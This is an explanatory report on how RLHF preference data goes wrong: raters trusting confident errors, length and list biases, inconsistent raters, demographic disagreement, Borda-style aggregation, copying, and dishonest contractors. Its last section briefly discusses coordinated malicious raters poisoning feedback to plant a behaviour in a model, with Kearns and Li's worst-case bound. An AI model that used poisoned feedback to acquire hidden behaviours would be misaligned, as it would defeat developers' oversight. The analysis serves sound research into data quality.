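The crowdworkers even got one comparison backwards. They reported factual errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found errors less often in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

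Complex language didn't mislead them in the same way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with an answer's complexity, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

Carelessness does not explain these results well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated them below the matching answer over 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression and let it influence their judgement of the details. This happened even though the crowdworkers were answering a separate question about accuracy, which weakens the case for asking raters about accuracy and tone separately.

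Factual errors are even harder to detect from an overall score. When another group scored answers from 1 to 5, a refusal to answer lowered the score by 0.95 points, while a factual error lowered it by only about 0.35. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68, though perhaps partly because better answers are also more assertive.

The main weakness of the study is that the people who supplied the reference answers also had a hypothesis to test. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, says they had a "vested interest" in the study and so took the time to check each answer properly. That interest would also be a reason to have someone else check the answers. The models in the study are now several generations old, and errors in newer models' answers may be harder to spot.

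### Length, lists and jargon

Ordinary preference data can't show whether raters like length itself, because longer answers usually contain more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore changed one feature at a time. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they did the following:

1. They took a question and had GPT-4o answer it.
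2. They had the model rewrite the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
3. They had it rewrite that version again to take the feature out.
4. They compared the two rewritten versions. Both had gone through the model's rewriting, so any other changes it tends to make should appear in both.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, where the questions were technical, the judges were three of the researchers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran the pairs through four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. The table leaves out pairs on which the human judges reached no majority for either answer:

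| Added feature | Human majority preferred it | Reward models preferred it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% | 16% |
| List formatting | about 90% | about 90% | 42% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | 32% |
| Flattery | about 50% | somewhat less often | 22% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | 57% |

People chose the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. In the earlier evidence, raters and forum voters favoured long answers, but the added length here was mostly padding. Part of the usual preference for long answers may therefore be a reasonable preference for their content.

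The judges also showed little shared preference when they compared lengths. Three people who choose at random between two answers are unanimous 25% of the time, or about 14% if they are as likely to call a tie as to pick either answer and the researchers drop pairs without a majority. The judges were unanimous on 16% of pairs. They did share a preference for lists, which nearly every majority preferred, often unanimously. That preference is an error only where a list makes the answer worse, and a list may make an answer easier to read.

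Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and only about 15% for lists. A majority vote of three people is noisy, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with it. But this noise doesn't explain why the models preferred the longer version 60% of the time and people only 34%. These rates mean the models disagreed with people on at least 26% of those pairs, mostly by preferring the longer version.

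Some of this lean was already in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons and found that when only one answer was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They treat these as human choices, though the collection combines several datasets and they don't break the results down by who made the choice. Jargon lost four-fifths of the controlled comparisons, so it may have won more often here because experts who write good answers also use technical terms. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the terms themselves.

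The models seem to have added to these patterns. In the controlled pairs, a feature's correlation averaged −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward model's choice. The researchers didn't train a model on data without the patterns, so they couldn't measure how much of the disagreement came from the data and how much from the models. Their closest test was to train the models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, mostly new ones in which the answer with the feature lost. This lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for jargon and vagueness, but disagreement rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery.

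When a trained model pads its answers, we can't conclude that its raters liked padding. If they didn't, hiring raters with better taste would not fix the problem.

### Agreement with the rater's own view

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Yet in the controlled experiment, people preferred the flattering version only about half the time, while the AI models used as judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time.

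These results are compatible because the people in the controlled experiment read flattery addressed to someone else. The researchers had generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A rater who loves modern art has no personal reason to enjoy an answer that agrees it is lazy. The experiment therefore measured whether people like a flattering tone, and it is weak evidence of how raters respond when an answer agrees with their own opinions.

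Raters' preference for their own view also differs from their trust in confidence, because its effect depends on who is in the pool. Suppose each rater picks the answer they agree with 70% of the time. If half the raters hold each view, the vote is 50/50. If 80% hold the same view, the answer matching that view gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the votes.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters don't even agree with themselves. In Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, this is a reason to ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost random answers. They sort ratings into four kinds:

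- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- A **constructed preference** is a judgement that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. Someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.
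- A **measurement artifact** comes from misreading the answer or misusing the scale. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question got 1 from a rater and, on another occasion, 47 from the same person.
- A **genuine preference** reflects what the rater really values, and is usually stable, though it may not be fully formed. A rater scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85.

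A pure non-attitude is random error, so it averages out in a large pool of raters. Errors from constructed preferences may also average out if different features stand out to different raters, but if the same word alarms everyone, their ratings all shift in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for contradictions in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical replies to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. They couldn't think of a reason to prefer one polite greeting to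 another, so they classified every contradiction about greetings as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

It is less clear how common such contradictions are. The main results found them in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM, but an appendix lists a rate of 55% across about 44,000 pairs. The larger set seems to include different replies to the same prompt, which a rater could reasonably score differently.

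Their second test used a dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent despite different wording:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Raters whose two ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
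| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in a company's app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor prompts produced about the same number of large contradictions, but the average rating changed much more for the reactor. For the app, the changes in individual ratings almost entirely cancelled, as the averaging view predicts. For the reactor, the average rating was 15 points lower when the prompt mentioned "manipulating boron levels" instead of overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms. More raters wouldn't remove that difference. Raters may have shared a reaction to alarming words, or they may have thought the requests weren't quite equivalent, since only one asked for a rapid increase in reactivity. Three pairs are too few to tell which result is typical.

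In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse than the other, for example because it described children abusing a cat more graphically. In about 8% of ratings on these pairs, the milder prompt was scored as worse by more than 15 points. One person gave the graphic version 6 and the milder one 100.

Consistency tests can't detect every shared bias. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or who always prefers lists, will pass a repeat test.

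### Whichever answer comes first

Ghafouri and colleagues also propose showing the same two answers in both orders, because survey research has found that order can influence choices. They didn't run this test, so they have no estimate of how often raters favour the answer they see first.

A developer can usually keep this bias from tilting the votes, however large it is, by showing each order to half the raters. Suppose that 60% of raters would choose answer A on its merits, but a fifth of all votes go to whichever answer appears first. If B always comes first, A gets only 0.8 × 60% = 48% and loses. If each answer comes first half the time, A gets 58% and wins. The bias still affects individual votes, but it now acts like random error that reverses 10% of votes, and the developer can offset that by collecting more comparisons.

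No such simple fix exists for tone, because the confident wording is part of the answer.

### The flipped harm verdicts

*Position* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If so, those raters' errors can't have cancelled out.

To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

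inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Across all raters, inconsistency and average rating had a correlation of −0.65.

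The 13 points are therefore the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent one would move the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure probably combines two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If this is the source of the figure, removing inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 of the 28 changes.

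Even 17 prompts is a lot, but the dataset makes flips likely. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they chose 64% of their prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm and only 2% from the two extremes. When raters split almost evenly on a prompt, removing any half of them can flip the result. The published analysis doesn't compare its flips with those from removing a random half of the raters, which would show how many come from inconsistency.

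It also doesn't establish which raters were right, because no reference answers exist for these prompts and many of them depend on value judgements. The stricter raters may have recognized dangers that others missed, or they may have treated every mention of a sensitive subject as harmful. The measure of consistency could also favour strict raters. Suppose one person gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 90, 92, 95, 90 and 93, while another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts get steadily worse. The measure would usually count the second person as less consistent, although they may have read more carefully.

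Random clicks on a scale with fixed ends pull ratings towards the middle, so they can produce a lean in one direction, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue ordinary noise can't do. If careful raters would give a prompt 80, and someone clicks at random a quarter of the time, with those clicks averaging 50, that person's average is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5. On harmful prompts, careless raters would look more permissive without sharing any view about harm. In reply to a similar objection, the researchers say the contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is an incomplete explanation at best.

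A developer can't easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance, since age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Repeating some items would reveal it more directly, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

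### Fatigue, deadlines and strain

Working conditions could make many raters worse at once, and the damage depends on how they choose answers when they are tired or rushed. Suppose that 60% of fresh raters pick the correct warfarin answer, and that half of all votes come from rushed raters. If the rushed raters click at random, the correct answer still gets 55% of the votes. If they rely on tone instead, and only 30% of them choose correctly, the correct answer gets 45% and loses the vote.

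Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that lasting psychological strain has an effect like the second one. They suggest that raters under strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in this state, and it changes their chance of choosing an answer by δ, then

change in the pool's vote share = f × δ

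With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even vote becomes 53/47, and the reward gap rises from zero to 0.12.

Shared conditions could also make raters' errors correlated. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the errors of any two raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Each group then counts as 200/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 9.6, independent raters, and all 1,000 raters count as about 48.

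These numbers are all illustrative. Reports from content moderation and safety labelling describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support, and people who compare AI outputs may work for the same contractors. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence about preference rating is limited, and they don't claim to know that strain has changed any model's training data. Their planned pilot study would look for the comforting style in the outputs of public models, but it couldn't show that the raters' condition caused it, because a developer might have chosen that style on purpose.

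Fatigue and time pressure play only a small part in the proposal, which uses time on task and session length as possible signs of strain. But a developer who records times and rater identities could test their effects by giving the same comparisons to some raters early in a session and to others late. If fatigue causes random clicking, late votes should be closer to 50/50. If it makes raters rely on the same cue, such as how confident an answer sounds, late votes should shift towards the more confident answers. A similar test could compare short and long deadlines.

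### Shared, random or unmeasured

Raters' trust in a confident tone is the best-supported shared error, because it led the crowd to miss mistakes and reversed a ranking. Raters also share a preference for lists, but this may not be an error. Contradictory ratings look mostly random, though results from the reactor prompts suggest that wording can sometimes shift the ratings of a whole pool of raters. Differences over padding also look mostly random, with raters leaning towards the shorter answer.

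None of these experiments estimates the correlation between human raters' errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that researchers have not directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters who share working conditions. The values of 0.21 and 0.39 in the earlier section came from AI judges.

An experiment like the one on assertiveness could estimate how strongly raters' errors are correlated if several crowdworkers judged each answer and specialists supplied the reference answers. Suppose each crowdworker misses half of the factual errors in confident answers. If they miss them independently, two crowdworkers will both miss the same error 25% of the time. If both miss it 40% of the time, the correlation is (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. For errors of that kind, even an unlimited number of crowdworkers would count as fewer than two independent raters.

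## When disagreement between groups of raters is bias

Confident errors seemed to mislead most raters, whoever they were, but raters can also divide along lines such as age, sex or politics. People use "group bias" for three different problems: the pool may not resemble the people whose preferences should count, raters may favour their own group, or raters may copy one another, so that many votes reflect the judgement of a few people. Hiring more people from the same source solves none of these problems, because the new raters come from the same mix of groups, have the same loyalties and can also copy one another.

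### A pool with the wrong mix

In one test conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. Suppose that the people the chatbot affects are half White and half Black, and that a developer follows the majority. A pool with the same mix gives

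0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 70% = 53% unsafe

while a pool that is 70% White gives

0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 70% = 46% unsafe

and the verdict reverses. With 100 raters, the second pool still has about a one in five chance of reaching the population's verdict by luck. With 1,000 raters, the chance is below 1%, so the larger pool is more reliably wrong.

The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with so few raters the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. Across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, race alone made no clear difference once they held other traits constant. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. A pool can therefore have the right share of women and of each ethnic group and still have the wrong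 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Ratings also varied with age, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They collected 27,375 ratings and found these differences:

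| Raters | Compared with | How they rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black raters | White raters | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably changes in the odds of a higher rating, which sound larger than the differences in the ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

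Differences between groups of raters vary from task to task. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which used general statements instead of AI outputs, men rated the statements as more offensive than women did, and the largest differences were between age groups. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. On a scale from 0 to 1, political ideology had an association of 0.27 with labelling a post as speculation and 0.17 with labelling it as hate speech. Most other demographic associations were small. A developer who measured how much stricter women are than men on one task therefore couldn't safely use that figure to correct ratings on another.

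The broadest evidence on differences between countries comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the contradictory greetings in the previous section. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 AI models and scored the replies. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

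Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who lets 100 people choose a model for everyone. When the choosers were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old, people outside that group tended to be less satisfied with the choice. A sample of 100 White Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than a representative sample of 100 Americans did, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the White sample, even though its choices left non-White people worse off.

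Quotas by country would miss much of the variation in raters' opinions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones, and opinions varied widely within every country.

The survey also found a problem that no choice of raters can fix. When 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, the values they expressed matched only 41% of people's preferences. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all the candidate answers are secular, religious raters can't show that they wanted a mention of faith. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers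 with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters.

### How a mixed pool becomes one score

Even when the pool has the right mix of raters, their preferences have to be combined into a single reward for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters want different things, the usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

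Suppose that raters compare a blunt, a gentle and a vague answer to the same question. Of these raters, 55% like the blunt one best, then the gentle one, then the vague one. The other 45% like the gentle one best, then the vague one, then the blunt one. The votes are:

| Answer | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Gentle | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
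| Vague | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The gentle answer wins, although most raters rank it second and would choose the blunt one over it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives the gentle answer a score about 0.53 higher than the blunt one, which predicts that 63% of raters would choose the gentle answer over the blunt one. In fact 45% do, and more votes would not change the prediction.

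*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts it as a failure that Borda can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Choosing the gentle answer could still be defended as a good compromise, since 45% of raters like the blunt one least. The effect of the vague answer is harder to defend. It is nobody's first choice, but without it in the data, the blunt answer would win 55/45. The developer can therefore change the winner by changing which losing answers raters see.

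Raters can do the same by misreporting. If the 55% pretended to prefer the vague answer to the gentle one, the gentle answer's count would fall to 45% and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to answer untruthfully.

Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. The same paper gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information lowers the benefit by one point for four-fifths of users and raises it by 50 points for the other fifth, users gain 9.2 points on average, but 80% of them vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The developer would have to ask people how much the information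 matters to them, or find out from another source.

### Favouring one's own group

In-group favouritism means judging an answer more kindly because it helps or flatters people like oneself. It differs from a wrong mix because it can distort the verdict of a perfectly representative pool. Imagine that 80% of a population belongs to one group, and raters compare an accurate account of that group's history with a flattering one. Without favouritism, 60% of everyone would choose the accurate account. If loyalty makes a quarter of those in the larger group switch, only 45% of that group chooses it, and its share of the whole vote is

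0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%

A larger representative sample would only measure this 48% more precisely.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens when people rate AI outputs. The closest is Sap and colleagues' 2022 work on social media posts, as summarized by Homan and colleagues. Raters' backgrounds and beliefs were correlated with how readily they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, and less so with how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African-American English. But people who take more offence at attacks on their own group may be recognizing a threat that others miss, and not necessarily favouring their group. The differences between men and women in Ali and colleagues' study are ambiguous in the same way, because all the prompts were about gender.

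A developer could test for favouritism by writing two versions of an answer that differ only in which group they praise or criticize, and showing each version to raters from both groups. If each group gives higher ratings to the version that favours it, group loyalty is the likely cause. The test fails when swapping the groups also changes the facts or the meaning, as it would in a joke about lynching.

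### Copying and discussion

Suppose that raters vote in turn, can see all earlier votes, and would each be right 60% of the time on their own. Once one answer is two votes ahead, the next rater has good reason to follow the others, because two votes outweigh one equally reliable opinion. From then on, everyone copies. The chance that the right answer is the first to get two votes ahead is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%

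The majority is therefore right about 69% of the time whether there are 101 raters or a million, while a majority of 101 independent raters would be right 98% of the time. When the copying pool is wrong, it is almost unanimous, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer far above the right one.

In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people estimated factual quantities and could revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates became more alike but collectively no more accurate. In a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues, people discussed factual questions in small groups and agreed on answers. Here, however, the average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of individual ones. AISI cites the 2018 experiment when it asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before rating.

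Participants in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw each other's numbers, which pulled their estimates together without indicating which were better. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, people could give each other reasons, and each group's answer stayed independent because the groups didn't hear one another.

Sharing reasons helps a lot if it lets an informed person convince the others. Suppose, as in the earlier pool, that one rater in five knows the right answer and the rest guess. A group of five contains at least one person who knows with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If that person always convinces the group, and groups without one guess, a group is right 84% of the time. The majority of 11 such groups would be right over 99% of the time, compared with about 93% for the same 55 people voting separately. But if the most confident person wins the argument, and confidence is unrelated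 to knowledge, each group is right only 60% of the time. Discussion therefore doesn't reliably help, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges gained nothing by discussing a debate they had read.

On matters of taste, discussion can make the data worse. If 70% of people prefer blunt answers to gentle ones and each group of five reports its majority's choice, 84% of groups will report that preference. The reward gap between blunt and gentle answers roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.64, though nobody's taste has changed. Discussion is the best method for correcting errors, but it also hides real differences in taste, so a developer has to know which of these is causing raters to disagree.

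### Error or legitimate difference

If every output has a knowable quality, as AISI assumes, raters who disagree can't all be right, and a developer should look for the most accurate pool, however unrepresentative it is. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), the source of most of the data that Homan and colleagues analysed, deliberately describes differences between raters as diversity rather than bias. It argues that a model may need to reflect these differences to work well for real users.

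AISI's assumption fits the warfarin question, and Aroyo and colleagues' approach fits questions of tone. The lynching conversation is harder because the right response depends on why the groups disagree. If Black raters recognize a danger that many White raters miss, a developer should follow their judgment even if they are 5% of the population. If both groups understand the conversation equally well but disagree about what a chatbot may joke about, perhaps their views should count in proportion to their numbers, or perhaps the views of the people the joke targets should count for more. A 70% White pool could give a poor verdict in either case, but a representative sample is a good remedy only in the second.

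People who want feedback to reflect differences between raters don't have to accept every preference. Kirk and colleagues, who argue for wide participation, ask whether there are limits to legitimate feedback. A preference can conflict with other people's interests. It can also harm the rater, for example when someone who doesn't know the risks wants a chatbot to seem human.

Ali and colleagues found that models trained on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. This suggests that majority voting discards useful information, although the models trained on individual ratings may simply have had more training data, since each answer had about three ratings. The comparison also takes lower toxicity as the goal, so it can't show whether the minority's ratings were correct.

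Several tests can help separate rater error from real differences of opinion. The most direct one compares raters with experts or reference items. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 US raters judge 350 conversations and removed 19 raters for poor work. The majority of the remaining raters disagreed with safety experts on 34% of the conversations, nearly always by rating as safe a conversation that the experts had rated unsafe. The raters may have missed real dangers, but the experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may just have applied a stricter policy than the public would choose. An expert label settles a disagreement only when the expert knows a fact that the raters don't.

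Ghafouri and colleagues describe how raters can read a word like "helpful" differently. Repeating questions won't reveal this problem. Asking raters to explain their choices may reveal it, and the remedy is clearer instructions.

A developer could also give both groups the facts they might lack and ask them to rate the conversation again. If White raters who read about the history of lynching then judge it as Black raters do, ignorance probably explains much of the gap. If the gap remains, a difference in values is a more likely cause. This test can mislead too, because people may change their answers to please the experimenter or keep them out of stubbornness.

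Removing unusual raters is riskier. Homan and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same response, or worked at a suspicious speed, and then inspected each one by hand before excluding them. Without that inspection, removing people for frequent disagreement would also remove sincere members of a small minority. In the set of 350 conversations, they excluded similar shares of Black raters (six of 29), White raters (five of 30) and Asian raters (five of 26), but none of the 22 Latino raters.

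A developer can use a reward model to detect disagreement between groups of raters even when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can infer from a drop like this that raters are applying different standards, but not what those standards are or which one is right.

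Even if raters made no errors, they would still want different things, and developers would have to choose between them. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with up to three others.

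## How common dishonest rating is and whether it can be stopped

The errors described so far came mostly from people who gave their own judgement. Dishonest raters instead click at random, copy a chatbot's answers, sabotage the data or misreport strategically. Some of these practices do far more harm than others, and the most harmful are not always the easiest to detect.

### What dishonest raters cost

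If a fraction a of raters is dishonest and clicks at random, the developer needs 1/(1 − a)² times as many comparisons, by the earlier formula for random flips. If those raters invert their answers instead, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2a)² times as many, because each of them also cancels an honest vote.

Copying a chatbot does a different kind of damage, which is easiest to calculate for numerical scores. Suppose each honest rater's score deviates independently from the truth with variance s², and a fraction a of the raters all submit the same chatbot's score, whose deviation has the same variance. The chatbot's deviation then adds a²s² to the variance of the average, however large the pool becomes. Even an unlimited pool is therefore only as precise as 1/a² independent raters.

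| Dishonest share | Data needed if they click at random | Data needed if they invert answers | Most independent raters the pool can equal if they copy one chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 400 |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 25 |
| 40% | 2.8 times | 25 times | 6 |

If a fifth of raters submit a chatbot's answers as their own, they can decide every majority vote. Suppose the other four-fifths are honest and right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. When the chatbot is wrong, the right answer gets 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the votes and loses. When the chatbot is right, the right answer gets 48% + 20% = 68% and wins. The majority vote of a large pool is therefore right exactly when the chatbot is.

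This could improve the data. In the earlier example, a fifth of the items misled most raters, so even an unlimited honest pool was right only 80% of the time. On those items, the right answer would get 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52% of the votes whenever the chatbot picked it. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the pool is too. But the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money, and on questions of taste the votes would no longer reflect what people like.

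If 20% of raters click at random (a = 0.2), a developer needs 1.6 times as much data as with only honest raters, and finding and discarding all the random clickers lowers this only to 1.25 times. Discarding raters who invert their answers saves more, lowering the requirement from 2.8 times to 1.25, though the Dawid-Skene method can also make use of their votes. Of the three groups, only discarding the copiers removes error that more data cannot reduce.

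Malicious raters who coordinate can do more harm than any of this. Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that if a fraction a of a learner's examples is malicious, no method can guarantee an error below a/(1 − a). With 10% malicious examples, that is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. For example, if one kind of question makes up 11.1% of all questions, honest examples of it are 0.9 × 11.1% = 10% of the data. If the malicious 10% all contradict them, the examples are evenly split and the learner can't tell which half is honest, so it may get the entire 11.1% wrong.

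The theorem describes the worst case, in which the malicious examples fall where they do the most harm. A bored contractor who picks the worse answer in whatever comparisons the platform assigns is much less dangerous. At a = 0.1, such raters multiply the data needed by 1.6, but they don't create a minimum error that more data can't remove. A low overall rate of dishonesty doesn't rule out that someone could poison the feedback to plant a particular behaviour in a model.

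### What contractors have told reporters

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that colleagues use AI and lose their jobs over it "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI showed him what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told him that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

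A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, described choosing at random without paying attention, or choosing the worst output on purpose. In a longer quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, this person doubts that it makes much difference, since hundreds of other people rate results too. The arithmetic supports this averaging view for ordinary comparisons. If one person in a pool of 300 raters inverts their answers, about 1.3% more data is needed.

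In June 2026, New Scientist had published similar accounts from three workers, all under false names, and HuffPost Greece summarized them. "Alice" said that every company she had worked for forbade AI use and tried to detect it, but that only careless people get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job looking for others who did the same. He said management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. "Carol" first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, and she ended up putting everything through one.

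Accounts like these show that the practices exist, how people carry them out and what reasons they give, but not how common they are. If "tons" means 100 people out of 5,000, the share is 2%, and a pool with that share of copiers is worth at most 2,500 independent raters. If it means 1,000 people, the share is 20% and the limit falls to 25. The number of dismissals is also a poor guide, because it leaves out everyone who wasn't caught and may include people who did nothing wrong. People who contact a journalist aren't a random sample of contractors, and several of those quoted have a stake in whether the practices can be stopped. Alice has a reason to believe that nobody can stop them, and Mercor has a reason to say that it does. The evidence of sabotage comes from one person.

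None of the contractors described misreporting to steer a model towards their own preferences. Such misreporting may be rare, or people may not think of it as cheating.

### Rates in crowdwork

The measured rates come from online surveys and writing tasks, where researchers can look for chatbot-like text. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model to summarize a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) found a rate of around 30% among workers given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use, such as by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

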